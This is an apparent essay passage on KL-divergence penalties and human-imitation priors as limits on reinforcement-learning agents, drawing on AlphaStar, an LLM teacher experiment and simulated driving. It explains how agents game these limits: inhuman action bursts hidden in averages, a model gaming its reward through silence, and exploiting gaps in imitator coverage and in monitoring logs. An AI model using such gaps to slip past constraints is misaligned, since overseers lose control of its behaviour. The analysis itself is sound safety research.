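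The divergence is zero when the agent and the imitator always choose actions with the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities become more different. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the agent always takes an action that the imitator takes 82% of the time, the divergence at that step is log(1/0.82), or about 0.2 nats.

A game is a long series of such choices. The probability of the whole series is the product of the probabilities at each step, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The divergence for the whole game is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step:

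KL(game) = E[KL(step 1) + KL(step 2) + … + KL(step T)]

This is the chain rule, and it means that harmless-looking steps can add up to something a person would almost never do. Suppose an agent gives 50 exact commands in a fight, each of which a person would get right 82% of the time. Each command adds only 0.2 nats to the divergence, but the burst adds about 10, and a person would get all 50 right only about once in 20,000 attempts. If the agent plays exactly like a person for its other 950 actions, its divergence averages 0.01 nats per action, so the burst doesn't show up in the average, just as bursts didn't show up in average APM.

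A penalty also allows an agent to deviate when the expected gain is larger than the penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 points per nat, the burst loses the agent 0.1 points. A win scores two points more than a loss, so the agent still benefits from the burst if it raises the chance of winning by more than five percentage points.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested what an agent does when its total divergence from the original model is capped. A language model played a teacher and was rewarded when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a cap of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of the 20 nats. By then, the original model also predicted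 more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence.

When the conversation was longer but the limit on total divergence stayed the same, silences did not become rarer, and with a limit of 20 nats they became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per word. AlphaStar's network also takes in the game so far, so an agent might similarly diverge sharply once to enter an unusual style of play and then continue it with little further divergence, though nobody has tested this.

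Another difficulty is that developers measure an agent's distance from an imitator, not from people. An imitator can't rule out everything that people never do, especially in situations missing from its training data. Suppose people never take a certain action but the imitator gives it a 1% chance. An agent that also takes it 1% of the time matches the imitator, yet does something no person would. Cohen and colleagues prove, for an idealised imitator, that an agent can exploit this uncertainty to pursue its reward almost without restraint after a new kind of event. Their experiment supports parts of this argument, but ordinary language models are far from the idealised imitator.

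One proposed imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the person, and asks for help when it is unsure. Nobody knows how to compute this efficiently, and an agent in a live match can't stop a fight to ask.

The order of the two distributions also matters. Under KL(π‖h), the penalty is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that h never takes. Under KL(h‖π), an agent that takes such an action 10% of the time and otherwise copies h receives a penalty of only log(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. Vinyals and colleagues describe minimizing the divergence "between the supervised and current policy", which could mean either order.

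### What the human prior did for AlphaStar

DeepMind added the penalty mainly to help the agent learn. DeepMind wanted it to "bias exploration towards human strategies", which the agent might otherwise have abandoned before learning to play them well. Staying close to human play made the agent much stronger, at least in the short training runs, where reinforcement learning raised the imitator's rating from 936 to 1,020 without the penalty and to 1,400 with it.

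The ratings don't show whether the penalty also kept the agent from exploiting its extra interface powers, as Vinyals and colleagues believe. To test this, they could have trained one agent with the penalty and one without it, then counted how often each commanded groups of units that a person could not have selected in time.

The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who advised DeepMind, said the final agent had the speed of the best professionals but a style "entirely its own". If he is right, the penalty still allowed many strategies that people don't use.

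The December 2018 agents are the main evidence against relying on human data. They too had started by imitating human replays, yet they produced inhuman bursts of actions in combat. DeepMind said in its January announcement that their training included policy distillation, in which one network learns to match another's choices, but did not say whether the agents had to keep matching the network that imitated humans.

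If the January agents were trained without the penalty, their bursts show only that starting from human play isn't enough to prevent them. If they were trained with it, the penalty failed to prevent the bursts when the cap was loose. The final agent had both a penalty and a tighter cap, so we can't tell from its behaviour which one restrained it. Training an agent with the final penalty under the January caps would show whether the penalty is enough without the tighter cap.

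Simulated driving gives a cleaner comparison. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained cars to reach a destination without crashing or leaving the road. They trained some with a KL penalty for diverging from a model that imitates human drivers, and others without the penalty. The imitator learned from as little as 30 minutes of human driving, while the cars practised against copies of themselves for the equivalent of about 60 years.

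| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an episode | 38 steps (3.8 s) | 64 steps (6.4 s) |
| Distance ahead of or behind the recorded human | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Drives with a collision that was the car's fault | 2.1% | 0.6–0.7% |
| Share of those collisions above 15 mph | 23% | 2% |

The cars without the penalty rushed because the training valued an early reward more than a late one. No rule limited either group of cars to human speeds, but the penalty removed much of the rushing. This is good evidence that a human prior can restrain a quantity that has no explicit limit. The penalty did not make the cars drive exactly like people. It used the reverse form of the divergence, which discourages inhuman actions without forbidding them.

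Cornelisse and colleagues tested the cars in simulation, mostly among recorded human drivers that could not react to them. In the 200 most difficult situations, the regularized cars caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of drives. It is unclear how much the result depends on the quality of the imitator.

Caps and human priors have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. A cap always holds, but only for the quantity it limits. A human prior can also influence quantities that nobody thought to limit, although an agent can depart from it when the reward is large enough.

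### Limits of the precedent

DeepMind chose AlphaStar's caps to make matches fair, but safety requires more reliability than fairness does. If an agent makes a burst of actions no human could match once every ten games, its rating may hardly change, but a car that drives dangerously on one journey in ten is unusable. A safety limit therefore has to hold even in rare situations, where records of human behavior contain the fewest examples.

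Staying within the human range doesn't make a system safe either, because people also cause harm. In the driving study, the most humanlike imitation model scored 0.755 for realism, against 0.725 for the cars with the penalty. But it caused collisions in 1.6% of drives, more than twice the rate for the cars with the penalty.

The failure was also unusually easy to find in StarCraft. The game recorded every command, DeepMind released the replays, and critics identified the bursts within days. The agent could affect the game only through commands, and every command passed through DeepMind's monitoring layer. But a system that works through many programs, or through people, may have effects that no single log records. Its developers might never discover that it was combining permitted actions in an inhuman way.

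Limiting a machine's speed does not limit the quality of its decisions. AlphaStar was about as strong with half its usual action allowance, and a machine with much better judgement could do a great deal with a few slow actions. Systems that imitate human reasoning, by contrast, can become faster than people but not fundamentally better at thinking, as *when to use quantilization* notes. Developers who want to limit both speed and judgement would need to combine imitation with a speed limit, and would have to give up some ability. Cohen and colleagues accept this loss in their own proposal, which they expect to allow "decently superhuman" performance but not the best that a machine could achieve.
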